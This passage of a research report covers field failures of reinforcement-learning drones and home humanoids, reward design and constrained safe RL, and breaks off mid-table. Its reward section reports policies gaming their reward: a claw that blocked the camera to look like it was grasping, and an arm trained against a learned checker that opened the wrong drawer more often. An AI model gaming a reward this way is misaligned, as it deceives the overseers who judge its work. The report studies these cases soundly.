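Two problems do not appear in those counts. The software switches to the next gate once the policy's position estimate crosses a line at the current one. In one flight the estimate never crossed the line, so the team aborted the flight, moved the line by 15 centimetres and excluded the flight from the results. On another track, the network that finds gates kept mistaking part of the room for a gate until the team covered that part. Verraest and colleagues disclose both problems, and neither fix is unusual in research, but a delivery company can't cover every confusing object along a street.

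In *End-to-End Image-Goal Navigation for Agile Quadrotors via Recurrent State Distillation*, Nascivera, Geles and Scaramuzza (2026) trained a policy to fly a drone to the spot where a target photograph was taken. The policy's only inputs were camera images, the target photograph and its own previous command. It first learned by imitating a teacher that was given the drone's true position, and RL then raised its success rate in simulation from 64.8% to 82.3%. In a real indoor arena, it succeeded in 21 of 25 flights, even though the system dropped 30.5% of the video frames it received.

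### Motors and batteries

In these records, errors in the physics model seem to have caused fewer crashes than errors in perception. On the Delft drone's fastest lap, the measured forces sometimes differed from the model by more than 30%, but the drone stayed stable. SkyDreamer finished all five laps of a flight in which the battery was so drained that the motors' top speed fell by about 30%, to below the lowest value in its training. It detected the loss and changed its path.

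The clearest failures of this kind damaged the motors. An early Delft policy switched the motors between minimum and maximum power, with almost nothing in between. This can be the fastest way to fly in a simulator that doesn't model heat, but it overheated the real motors. The SkyDreamer team's early policies often behaved the same way, and Verraest and colleagues warn that this can burn motors out. Both teams solved the problem by penalising abrupt changes in the commands. A short test might miss this fault, because motors take time to heat up.

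### Conditions missing from training

SkyDreamer's only crash involved a drone whose camera was mounted at angles outside the range used in training. The team had measured those angles before take-off, so a simple check against that range could have kept the drone on the ground.

An older study shows that the same thing can happen because of a software setting. Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2024), in *Quantifying the Sim-To-Real Gap in UAV Disturbance Rejection*, flew an octorotor (a drone with eight rotors) weighing about 10 kilograms outdoors in Massachusetts. A conventional autopilot kept it in the air. The RL policy only counteracted the wind, adjusting the target velocity by up to 1 metre per second every half second.

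The researchers made five flights and replicated them in simulation with the same estimated wind. On the shorter route, the real drone was on average 1.18 metres from the straight line between waypoints, compared with 0.49 metres in simulation. In simulation, the team had defined the safe corridor as 2 metres either side of that line. The real drone spent 16% of its time outside the corridor on the shorter route and 21% on the longer one, while the simulated drone almost never left it.

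Coursey and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing the distribution of each measurement in real and simulated flight, and found that heading differed most. The simulated drone always faced the same way, but the real autopilot turned the drone towards each new waypoint. Turning also changed the wind's direction relative to the drone's heading, which may have made the policy's wind estimates less accurate. The mismatch was greatest on southward legs, when the real drone faced the opposite way from the simulated one.

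The researchers consider the performance adequate for uses that allow a wider corridor, such as 5 metres. That leaves very little margin, because the largest deviation was 4.99 metres, on a flight with wind of only about 4 metres per second. They did not compare the real flights with flights of the same drone without the policy, so the results can't show whether the policy helped.

Training also often leaves out moving obstacles. *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a drone trained only among stationary obstacles and then flown in laboratory courses and outdoor forests. Its developers ran ten real trials at each speed and difficulty level indoors, and it succeeded in every trial in the two easier environments. It also avoided a single obstacle moving at 0.5 metres per second in all ten real tests. In simulation, with many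 moving obstacles, it succeeded in only 64 of 100 trials. People usually walk more than twice as fast as the obstacle in the real tests, so the simulated result is probably a better guide to the risk in crowded places.

### Other aircraft

In Abu Dhabi in 2025, the organisers also ran races with four autonomous drones at once, and none of the teams had built in collision avoidance. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (Azhari, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the entry from KAIST, a South Korean university. The team planned to rely on differences in speed to keep the drones apart. Two of the four drones in KAIST's group crashed, and no drone in the other group finished.

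The Delft drone's collision shows why the plan was weak. The drone started first and flew fastest, so it stayed clear of the others until it began to lap them.

The Delft laboratory won the main multi-drone race in January 2026, according to ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026), a press release from the organisers. In one four-drone race that month, however, two drones hit gates almost immediately, a third spiralled off course and only one finished, according to Khaleej Times' *بذكاء الإنسان وإصراره.. "مينتشان كيم" يهزم الطائرات ذاتية القيادة في أبوظبي*. Aisha Al Shehhi, a researcher with the TII Racing team, told the newspaper that turbulence from one drone can disturb a nearby drone's sensors until that drone loses control. A drone would therefore need to avoid the air that other aircraft disturb, as well as detect the aircraft themselves.

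At the same event TII Racing set the fastest autonomous lap, at 12.03 seconds, but lost to the human champion MinChan Kim, five races to four. In the deciding race its drone hit a gate and could not recover. Al Shehhi said the ability to recover was what separated Kim from her team's drone. Swift had the same weakness in 2023. It is unclear from the coverage whether TII Racing trained its controller with RL, so these results are evidence about autonomous racing drones in general.

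### Conventional controllers on the same tasks

KAIST's drone allows a rare comparison with the Delft drone, because both flew the same track with the same hardware. KAIST's software planned a path in advance and followed it with model predictive control. The drone came third in the time trial, finishing in 36.8 seconds and flying at up to 12 metres per second.

The team then raised the target speed to 14 metres per second, a setting it had not tested. The drone finished the first lap a second faster but crashed into a gate on the second lap. So the conventional controller also failed when its operators raised its speed, and at a much lower speed than the Delft drone's. The event ranked each team by its best run, so the official results can't be used to calculate a crash rate for either design.

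Both designs also depended on accurate estimates of the drone's position. On eight recorded flights, KAIST's estimate was off by an average of 1.04 metres before it was corrected using the gates and 0.56 metres afterwards. Replacing a learned controller with a conventional one would not remove this source of crashes.

Nascivera and colleagues tested more flights, but only in simulation. They compared their learned policy with visual servoing, a conventional method that steers by matching features in the camera image to features in a target photograph. They gave the conventional controllers perfect information about the drone's motion and the depth of each scene, which the learned policy did not have. The table shows results from 1,000 flights in unfamiliar buildings, with the conventional controllers limited to commands of 1 metre per second.

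| Method | Reached the target | Crashed | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 823 | 89 | 88 |
| Visual servoing, ordinary feature matching | 408 | 26 | 566 |
| Visual servoing, perfect feature matching | 746 | 252 | 2 |

The learned policy reached the target about twice as often as ordinary visual servoing but crashed more than three times as often. When visual servoing lost track of the features, the drone usually came almost to a stop in the air. A success rate counts both hovering and crashing as failures, although hovering is much less dangerous than hitting a wall or a person.

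In a second set of buildings, however, the learned policy crashed less often than ordinary visual servoing, 53 times in 1,000 flights compared with 67. Its success rate was higher there too, at 93% compared with 80%.

### Regular service, and the flights nobody reports

One learned controller that has worked for long periods outside the laboratory steered balloons rather than drones. Loon, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, used high-altitude balloons to provide internet access. In *Nature* in 2020, Bellemare, Candido and colleagues described an RL policy that kept the balloons near their stations, including in a 39-day controlled experiment over the Pacific. The policy did better than Loon's previous algorithm.

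Loon's balloons had no sideways propulsion, so the policy could only make them rise, sink or hold their height to catch a wind blowing in a useful direction. A bad choice made a balloon drift away, but it stayed afloat. A racing drone at 20 metres per second covers a metre in 50 milliseconds, which leaves little time to correct a bad choice, so Loon's record is poor evidence about drones with rotors.

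None of the drone flights described above was part of a commercial service. Some companies may use RL in their drones without announcing it, but outside assessors can't use flight records they can't see.

The published flights are also a selected sample, because researchers publish when a method works and choose which network to fly, in which room and on which day. Their definitions of success differ too, as these counts of real flights show.

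| Drone | Successful flights | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|
| Delft racer, M23 | 38 of 43 | Completing the course |
| SkyDreamer, small tracks | 15 of 15, with one aborted flight excluded | Five laps without a crash |
| SkyDreamer, large track | 5 of 6 | Two laps, even if the drone touched a gate |
| Zurich photograph task | 21 of 25 | Arriving within 15 cm and 10° of the target, almost at rest |
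| Laboratory obstacle courses | 14 of 17 | Reaching the goal without touching anything |

SkyDreamer succeeded in five of six flights on the large track, but it audibly brushed a gate in three of those five. The laboratory obstacle courses counted contact as failure, and by that standard SkyDreamer would have succeeded in only two of the six flights.

Few papers give total flight time, but readers can sometimes calculate it. M23's 43 flights lasted about 23 seconds each, or roughly 17 minutes in total. SkyDreamer's 75 laps without a crash took a little over four minutes. In one morning, a single delivery drone could fly for longer than both combined.

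Competitions reveal more failures than laboratory papers do, because the audience sees the crashes. But the detailed accounts by Bahnam and colleagues and Azhari and colleagues come from the teams that placed first and third out of 14. Azhari and colleagues mention numerous crashes among the competing teams. Accounts from the teams that crashed most often would probably be the most useful for safety, but those teams had the least reason to write a paper.

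## How home robots with learned controllers have performed and failed outside the lab

A home robot usually runs several learned networks at once, only some of them trained with RL. Its failures are therefore harder to trace than those of a racing drone, which a single policy controls for the whole course.

### Which skills come from reinforcement learning

RL suits balance and walking well because a simulator can model a robot's own body fairly accurately, and a reward for staying upright and following the requested motion is simple to write. Handling objects is harder to learn this way. Figure's *Helix Accelerating Real-World Logistics* describes a robot that sorts packages ranging from rigid boxes to soft bags, a variety that is difficult to simulate. The robot learned from human demonstrations instead, and Figure found that eight hours of well-chosen recordings were enough.

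Robot makers don't always disclose which method trained which skill. Figure doesn't say how it trained the layer of Helix 02 that moves the arms and hands, which sits above the RL-trained balance layer. 1X (2026) says it runs RL in the Isaac Lab simulator, but that doesn't show which of its NEO robot's skills came from RL. According to smartmania.cz's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a single model, Redwood, controls both NEO's walking and its hands, so Figure's division into layers may not apply to NEO.

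| System | Balance and walking | Handling objects |
|---|---|---|
| Figure's Helix 02 | RL in simulation | Method not stated |
| Figure's Helix 2.5 | Unclear | Training on human behaviour, then on examples of each chore |
| Figure's package sorter | Unclear | Imitation of demonstrations |
| 1X's NEO | Unclear | Partly from sessions in which a person steers the robot |

Even when the two layers are separate, they control the same body. In a four-minute kitchen demonstration of 61 actions, Helix 02 closed a drawer with its hip and lifted the dishwasher door with its foot because its hands were full. If its hip had hit a child, an investigator would need logs from both layers to tell whether the fault lay in the movement the upper layer commanded or in how the RL-trained layer carried it out. A safety test that covered only the hands would miss such contact.

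### Thirty unfamiliar homes

The largest public test of a humanoid in strangers' homes is Figure's trial of Helix 2.5, which the company published on 17 September 2026. Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had its robots tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (Park, 2026) details the design.

Figure had collected no data in any of the homes. It set aside the test toys, towels and bedding before the experiments began, then used an AI model and human reviewers to check that none of them appeared in the data used to teach the chores. The robots worked with the sofas, beds and folding surfaces already in each home. Staff scattered the toys, crumpled the towels and pulled the bedding about without following a fixed layout. Each chore had its own version of the network, whose weights stayed the same in all 30 homes.

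So the homes and objects were new to the robot, but the chores were not. Figure had taught each one with examples recorded elsewhere.

The experiment compared two policies with the same architecture and chore data. One started from random weights, while the other had first trained on Index, Figure's dataset of human behaviour. Index contains more than 16 million videos, according to NOWnews' *免特訓直接上工！* (2026). Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports that the evaluation was blind and that Figure set the grading rules in advance.

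| Chore | What the robot had to do | Time limit | With Index | Without Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying | Put all 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 1 minute per toy | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
| Towels | Fold all four and put them in a basket | 3 minutes per towel | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
| Bed | Place two pillows and both duvet corners, and smooth the duvet | 1 minute per pillow and per side | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
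| All | | | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

Figure's own text gives 9% for the policy without Index, although the counts work out at 8.3%.

Trials received no partial credit, so a perfectly folded towel that missed the basket counted as a failure. So did any trial that ran out of time or in which a person stepped in for safety. The scores are therefore lower than the robot's success rate at each step. If success on each of the four towels were independent, a 62% chance of finishing all of them would correspond to about 89% per towel, because 0.89⁴ ≈ 0.62. The same calculation gives a success rate of about 94% per toy.

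The rise from 8% to 56% in homes the robot had never seen is generalisation in the ordinary sense, though the robot is still far from dependable. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports that two competitors criticised the results. One of them, Nikolai Ensslen, who is developing his own humanoid systems, said the results prove that imitation learning can't generalise, but he set the bar too high by requiring a system that generalises to work in a new place every time.

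Tony Zhao, who runs the home robot company Sunday Robotics, made the better objection: useful work takes reliability as well as generalisation. His company had reported 778 successes in 785 attempts at folding clothes (99.1%). 极客公园 points out that this result isn't directly comparable with Figure's, because each Sunday attempt was one garment and each Figure attempt was four towels. Even so, at 99.1% per garment, a robot would finish four in a row about 96% of the time, compared with Figure's 62%. The garments, rooms and grading also differed, so this comparison is rough.

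Earlier work also suggests that training on data from a variety of homes greatly improves a robot's performance. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, compared its full π0.5 model with versions that were each trained without a different part of the data. On tasks close to the training data, the full version succeeded 83% of the time, and the version trained without recordings from robots in many other homes succeeded 57% of the time. On tasks further from the training data, the full version followed its instructions 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the version without those recordings. A robot that fails to follow an instruction may pick up the wrong object, such as a knife.

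### Failing a chore and hurting someone

None of these percentages measures danger. Standing still until time runs out counts as a failure even though it is harmless, while a robot that puts every toy in the basket counts as successful even if it swung its arm through the space where a toddler would normally be sitting.

Figure's rule about safety interventions is the closest thing to a measure of danger, since it applies to trials in which a supervisor saw something worrying. But the scores combine those trials with the slow ones and the missed baskets, so the 183 failures could include many interventions or almost none. An assessor would want a separate count of interventions, with the reason for each.

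The amount of testing was also small. The time limits for the 420 trials add up to about 72 hours, and the true total was probably lower. The accounts by Park, Infobae and 极客公园 do not mention any residents, children or pets moving around during the trials. The reporter for 极客公园 thought the homes in the videos still looked like 30 well-lit showrooms.

Greater skill can create new hazards. Infobae reports that Helix 2.5 corrected its own mistakes by stepping back, changing its stance or walking round the bed to fix a fold. These corrections raise the success rate, but they also mean the robot sometimes walks backwards in a small room, at a moment a person nearby can't easily predict.

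### Using RL to improve the hands

A policy learned by imitation is about as good as its demonstrations, and usually somewhat worse. RL can then improve the policy through practice on the real robot. A person watches and takes over when the robot is about to fail, and the training uses both the robot's attempts and the person's corrections.

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that policies succeeded nearly every time after 1 to 2.5 hours of practice on real robot arms. On average, they succeeded about twice as often as policies trained by imitation. The person supervising the robot had to step in less as training went on. These were laboratory tasks at a fixed workstation, with nobody walking through.

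In November 2025, Physical Intelligence applied a related method to a much larger model, π\*0.6. It trained a second network to predict how close the robot was to finishing its task, and used the predictions to label each recorded action as better or worse than expected. It then trained the policy on all the labeled actions and had it produce the better kind. On some of the hardest tasks, this roughly halved the failure rate and more than doubled the work done per hour. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption.

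Time between interventions is a more useful measure of safety than success rate because it reflects how often someone had to act. It is still imperfect, since a supervisor may step in only to save time or may miss a hazard.

The extra speed is also a safety concern, because an arm moving 1.5 times as fast hits with 2.25 times the energy. A policy trained to copy human demonstrations stays roughly within human speeds, but an RL reward for finishing sooner removes that limit. Even without RL, Figure's "sport mode" runs its package sorter faster than the people who demonstrated the job.

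### NEO and the people who steer it

1X's NEO is the home humanoid closest to reaching ordinary buyers in the United States. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month by subscription. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that it will arrive with what 1X calls basic autonomy.

In 1X's demonstration videos, NEO takes a mug from someone and carries it to the kitchen, waters a plant and puts dishes away. According to smartmania.cz, the first owners' robots will be able to do only simple chores alone and are supposed to learn others over time. 1X will block cooking at first. Vargas (2026) writes in *Home robots can already walk* that NEO's hands can sense touch and control their force, but that the robot still lacks the reliable autonomy that everyday chores require.

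If NEO hasn't learned a job, the owner can have a 1X employee in the United States steer it with a virtual reality headset while seeing through its cameras. The owner has to schedule each session and then let the operator in by voice or phone. Lights on the robot's head change colour while the operator is connected. 1X promises to blur people in the picture and to respect rooms that the owner marks as off limits. Owners can also steer NEO themselves from anywhere, using the app and a headset.

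Computerra's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры* (2026) describes NEO as working under an operator's control, but according to smartmania.cz, it is meant to work independently by default. Both could be accurate if NEO turns out to need a person for most of its useful work.

When a person operates a home robot remotely, an accident may not be the fault of a learned policy. The operator may misjudge a distance through the cameras, or the connection may lag. But the robot probably still has to balance itself, because an operator wearing a headset can't correct a stumble over the internet in time. The balance controller could therefore still cause an accident.

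The sessions also produce training data for later versions of NEO's software, which would need safety tests of their own.

### How many robots are in homes, and how often they fall

The number of NEOs in customers' homes in December 2026 is unclear and may be very small. 1X opened its factory in Hayward, California in April, with the capacity to build 10,000 robots a year. The company says it sold its whole first year's production within five days of opening orders. The first robots off the line went to 1X's own laboratory and to internal testing in homes. *Robotics startup plans to build 10,000 home robots in California* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported in May that shipments should begin by the end of the year, and on 10 November smartmania.cz still wrote about the first owners in the future tense. The investment firm EQT plans to place 10,000 of the robots in companies it owns, so some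 won't go to homes.

Other American makers are further behind. In September, Figure was selling its robots to businesses but not to households, according to NOWnews. Tesla has delayed customer deliveries of its Optimus humanoid to late 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). Tesla's CEO, Elon Musk, blamed the robot's hands, durability and AI.

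China has moved faster. PrimeBOT began delivering two models of personal robot in seven Chinese cities on 1 October, at prices from 19,999 yuan (about $3,000), and had built 10,000 by early November, according to Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*. That figure doesn't measure how many are in homes, because it counts robots built, and buyers may include shops and schools as well as families.

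Industry-wide shipment figures suggest that few humanoid robots were in homes by mid-2026. Manufacturers shipped nearly 25,000 in the first half of the year, according to estimates from the research firm IDC reported in Exame's *A China criou um robô de 4 metros que levanta meia tonelada* (2026). Research, education, shows and government data-collection centres took 69% of them, leaving fewer than 8,000 for every other use, including factories, warehouses and shops.

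The most useful safety measurement for legged robots would be how far they walk between falls. Companies that sell four-legged robots whose walking is partly trained with RL could have published this measurement for years, but makers publish production numbers much more readily. Figure's account of Helix 02 gives the number of actions, the length of the task and the sensitivity of the fingertips, which can detect 3 grams, but not the number of falls.

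A low fall rate can still mean many falls. Suppose 10,000 home humanoids each walk 1 kilometre a day and fall once every 100 kilometres. Together they would fall 100 times a day. In most of these falls the robot would hit only the floor, but in a few it could land on someone.

A usable fall rate would also have to come from homes or similar surroundings, because a humanoid that walks for months on a level factory floor encounters few loose rugs, toys or dogs. The maker should say whether the rate includes stumbles that the robot recovers from, falls into furniture, and falls while someone was steering.

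### Injuries and near misses

Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the humanoid robot maker Figure, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He says that Figure dismissed him in September, days after he warned its chief executive and chief engineer about the robots' safety.

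He claims that the Figure 02 robot produced more than enough force in testing to fracture a human skull, according to Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*. Futurism reports that the complaint also describes a malfunction in which a robot suddenly punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a gash a quarter of an inch (6 millimetres) deep in the stainless steel door.

Gruendel also claims that Figure "gutted" a safety plan he had presented to two prospective investors, and did so in the month it closed a large funding round. Figure denies the allegations. Thubron reports in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* that the company says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and will discredit his claims in court.

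The two physical claims, even if both are true, point to different problems. Motors strong enough to fracture a skull are a hardware hazard under any controller, learned or hand-written, and a remedy would have to limit the force or keep people away. The punch would be a failure of control, but its cause is unknown. It could have come from a learned policy, a faulty sensor, a software error outside the network or an engineer's test command. The allegations are also about Figure 02, whereas the Helix 2.5 trials used the newer Figure 03.

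The setting can contribute a lot to a robot's safety. Figure 02 worked for about 1,250 hours at BMW's plant in South Carolina in 2025 and moved more than 90,000 metal parts, but the pilot involved extra safety barriers and partitions, according to Market Business News. With people behind a barrier, a sudden punch from the robot would damage only equipment. Homes won't have these partitions, so the same movement in a kitchen could kill someone.

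In its best-known near miss, NEO almost fell while closing a dishwasher door during one of its first trials for journalists. It also took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the refrigerator. According to smartmania.cz, a person with a headset was steering all of these movements, so the robot did not decide on its own to push the door. A weakness in the balance controller could still have caused the near fall, or the operator may have leaned the robot too far.

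A robot in China reportedly kicked a child in 2026. A kick like this can come from a preset routine, a balance policy taking a quick step to avoid a fall, or a person using a remote control, and the contact alone can't show which. The setting may matter as much as any of these if the organisers let children stand within reach of a machine that can't detect them. To tell these explanations apart, an investigator would need the robot's record of commands and sensor readings, its software version, and a log of who was in control at that moment.

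## Building safety into training

Developers can try to prevent accidents during training because they write the reward from which the policy learns. The simplest precaution is to subtract points for a crash.

### How a crash penalty competes with speed

Published drone racing rewards often set a low penalty for crashing. In *Dream to Fly* (2025), the drone gains 10 points for passing a gate and loses 4 for a collision. *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026) lists two settings, one with 1 point per gate and the other with 4. The drone loses 4 points for a crash in both.

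As with Swift, the larger cost of a crash is usually the loss of later points. Suppose a cautious route would earn another 100 points and a faster one 110, but the faster one has a probability p of an immediate crash. Ignoring discounting, the faster route earns more on average whenever

110(1 − p) − 4p > 100

which is true for any p below 8.8%. Raising the penalty from 4 points to 100 lowers that threshold only to 4.8%. Even with a penalty of 1,000 points, training would favour the faster route at any crash risk below 0.9%.

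Very large penalties can also hinder training. Verraest and colleagues dropped the collision penalty from SkyDreamer's reward because it hindered training and added nothing useful beyond the future reward that a crash already forfeits. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) found that larger penalties made PPO training unstable for a simulated drone learning to avoid moving obstacles. An untrained policy crashes constantly, so a huge penalty may mostly teach it not to approach the goal.

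The size of the penalty is also a poor guide to how cautious the finished policy will be. Bahnam and colleagues used the same crash penalty, 10 points, for all six networks they trained for Abu Dhabi, from the fastest to the most reliable. The most reliable, M23, was cautious because of other settings.

### When the reward measures the wrong thing

A policy can also earn reward without doing the intended task. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts a well-known case in which people judged from video clips whether a robotic claw was grasping an object. The policy learned to place the claw between the camera and the object, so that the claw only appeared to be grasping it.

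In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) documented a similar failure on a physical robot arm. They fine-tuned a policy in simulation to open the middle drawer. The reward came from Robometer, a neural network that scores success from camera images. They then ran the policy on a real arm without further training. For comparison, they trained other versions using the simulator's own record of whether the right drawer had opened. Each row of the table covers 120 real trials.

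| Reward used in fine-tuning | Opened the right drawer | Failed and opened the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer with corrected images | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Robometer training raised the success rate but nearly tripled the rate of wrong-drawer failures. A developer who checked only the success rate would have approved the policy.

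The initial policy mostly failed by making little progress, and Robometer gave those attempts low scores. But it scored opening the wrong drawer nearly as highly as opening the right one, so training replaced the low-scoring failures with both right-drawer and wrong-drawer openings. The usual accuracy check didn't reveal this problem because most failures were easy, low-scoring ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Robometer's performance was 0.85 for telling successes from all failures, but only 0.54 for telling them from wrong-drawer failures.

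The correction in the last row was to redraw the simulated images with every object not named in the instruction back in its original place, so opening the wrong drawer earned no reward.

In a home, the wrong object could be a knob on the cooker. Developers should therefore count each kind of failure separately and evaluate the final policy with a checker that was not used to train it. According to the survey *No Free Checker* (2026), research on how far robot policies can exploit learned checkers is largely undeveloped. The existing evidence comes from the developers of each reward model.

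### Giving safety its own budget

A *constrained Markov decision process* separates harm from reward. At each step the simulator records a reward r and a cost c, which might be 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. In the notation of As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, slightly simplified, the aim is to

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

where C(π) = E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ] is the expected discounted cost and d is the budget. The developer sets a limit on collisions and no longer has to guess how many points a collision should cost. That guess is hard to get right. When Mestres and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to squat, an ordinary penalty worked about as well as their constrained method, but only with a suitable weight, which they had no way to know in advance.

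The most common way to solve the constrained problem is the Lagrangian method, which combines the two quantities as

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

The multiplier λ is the current price of one unit of cost, and training adjusts it automatically.

1. Training starts with λ at zero or a small positive value.
2. Many simulated robots run the current policy, and the software estimates the average cost C.
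3. An algorithm such as PPO updates the policy to increase J − λC.
4. The software changes λ to max(0, λ + η(C − d)), where η is a step size.
5. The cycle repeats with the new policy and the new price.

With a crash-rate budget of 0.01, a measured crash rate of 0.05 and η = 50, λ rises by 2 in each round until crashes become less frequent. If the crash rate falls below 0.01, λ falls too, which reduces the penalty for crashes. Where taking risks increases reward, training therefore tends to push the crash rate up to the budget.

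The penalty also adjusts late, so training can alternate between policies that exceed the safety limit and policies that stay within it. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that most of the algorithms in one simulated comparison struggled to find a consistently safe policy because of this oscillation. *CSPO* (2026) reduced the swings and recovered faster than Lagrangian methods. In *CAPSULE* (2026), a Lagrangian method earned more reward than the other methods on a simulated hopping robot because it broke the constraints most often. A developer could easily save the network while it is exceeding the limit, so constraint violations need to be measured again once the weights are frozen.

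### What an average leaves out

Suppose each crash has a cost of 1, with no discounting, and the budget is 0.01 per flight. A policy that crashes once in every 100 flights meets this constraint exactly. A delivery company with 10,000 flights a day would have 100 crashes a day.

The crashes need not be spread evenly across flying conditions. If strong gusts occur in 1% of the training flights, a policy could crash in every one of those flights and still meet the budget of one crash in 100. The operator of a drone in a windy city would then see a far higher crash rate.

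Discounting loosens the limit further. With γ = 0.99, a crash at step 100 adds about 0.37 to the discounted cost, so 2.7% of flights could crash at that step without exceeding the same limit of 0.01.

Other kinds of constraint are stricter. Suppose two policies each make 100 flights. Policy A brushes against something with 1 joule of energy on every flight. Policy B touches nothing on 99 flights and hits a person with 100 joules on the remaining one. Both policies average 1 joule per flight.

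| Constraint | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average impact of at most 1 joule per flight | Met | Met |
| Impacts above 10 joules on at most 1% of flights | Met | Met |
| Average of at most 10 joules over the worst 1% of flights | Met | Broken |
| No impact above 10 joules at any moment | Met | Broken |

The third row uses a measure called conditional value at risk. It helps most when the cost records how severe an impact was, since a yes-or-no crash count gives a scratch and a fractured skull the same value. The measure is hard to estimate because the worst 1% of 1,000 flights is only ten flights.

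The last row is a *state-wise* constraint, which is closest to what people usually mean by "safe". Training alone can't establish that it holds, because simulated robots visit only some of the possible states. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) describes a robot that broke no hard limit in 5,000 simulated episodes. On hilly ground, however, it exceeded one soft limit 12% to 15% of the time and another 5% to 8% of the time.

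Mestres and colleagues wanted to limit the probability that anything unsafe happens during an episode, which is the second kind of constraint. A single yes-or-no signal for each episode tended to stall learning, so they limited the expected number of unsafe steps instead. If flights contain on average no more than 0.01 unsafe steps, at most 1% of flights can contain any. On the simulated squatting task, their method violated the limits less than a Lagrangian version of PPO and performed very similarly.

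### Budgets met in training and broken in use

A constraint also holds only under the conditions in which the developer measured it. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated delivery vehicle with penalties for collisions and for time in unsafe zones. They required it to reach its goal in at least 60% of trials, collide in no more than 10% and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones.

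In 1,000 trials with random starting positions, the vehicle reached the goal 60.2% of the time, collided in 7.56% of trials and spent an average of 15.94 steps in the zones. The researchers judged this a pass. When a verification team started the vehicle close to the obstacle in 250 further trials, it reached the goal in only 57.6% and averaged 23.48 steps in the zones, failing both requirements.

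The first result was weaker than it looked, even for random starts. The requirement set a maximum of 20 steps, but the test reported an average of 16, so many individual trips could have exceeded the limit.

The same problem has also occurred on real machines. In one study, As and colleagues trained policies for a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot, using both constraints and domain randomisation. The policies stayed within the safety limit in simulation but greatly exceeded it on the hardware.

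SPiDR raises the safety cost wherever the simulator is unreliable. At every training step, several simulators with different physical parameters predict what will happen next. SPiDR adds more cost the more these predictions disagree, so the policy learns to avoid those situations. It met the safety budget on both the car (five trials per policy) and the Go1 (ten per policy), and the Go1 completed every trial without falling. With RAMU, a rival safe RL method run with its default settings, the robot followed its commands in only about 12% of trials and fell in the rest.

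This is some of the better hardware evidence for safe RL, although ten trials are very few. SPiDR's proof assumes that the added penalty is large enough to cover the simulator's true error, which nobody can confirm without real data. Simulators will also agree if they all omit the same effect. If none models a sensor overloaded by vibration, for example, their agreement is not evidence that the controller is safe when that fault occurs.

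Mestres and colleagues also ran their policies on real machines, a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone. The drone avoided two approaching obstacles, which shows that the policy can transfer to hardware, but they compared violation rates in simulation.

### Choosing only among certified controllers

Developers can also remove the dangerous options before learning starts. In *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control*, Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026) built 81 conventional controllers for a simulated 1.5-kilogram quadrotor. The controllers differ in how quickly they correct errors. A neural network trained with RL picks one of them ten times a second and never commands the motors directly.

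The engineers certify the library first. Let z be the list of 14 tracking errors, such as those in position and velocity. For controller i, the errors change over time according to

dz/dt = Aᵢz + (a bounded disturbance from the moving target)

The engineers then look for a single matrix P that satisfies

AᵢᵀP + PAᵢ ⪯ −Q for all 81 controllers

where P and Q are positive definite (zᵀPz and zᵀQz are above zero unless every error is zero). The quantity V = zᵀPz then works like height in a bowl. Every controller moves the drone downhill, except perhaps near the bottom, where the moving target can push it up a little. A drone that starts inside the bowl can't climb over the rim, whatever order the network uses the controllers in. The guarantee therefore covers even an untrained network that chooses at random. Certifying each controller separately would not be enough, because switching between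 two stable controllers can make a drone unstable.

The proof assumes that the model matches the drone exactly, that information arrives without delay and that the motors never reach their limits. It guarantees only that tracking errors stay within bounds, not that the drone will avoid obstacles or people.

Tsai and colleagues compared the learned choice of controller with one fixed controller from the same library and with a network that chose from a wider, uncertified library. "Safe" in the table means the simulated drone stayed off the ground, stayed within 6 metres sideways and tilted no more than about 60°. "On time" means it reached its target by a deadline.

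| Condition | Fixed controller: safe / on time | Certified library: safe / on time | Uncertified library: safe / on time |
|---|---|---|---|
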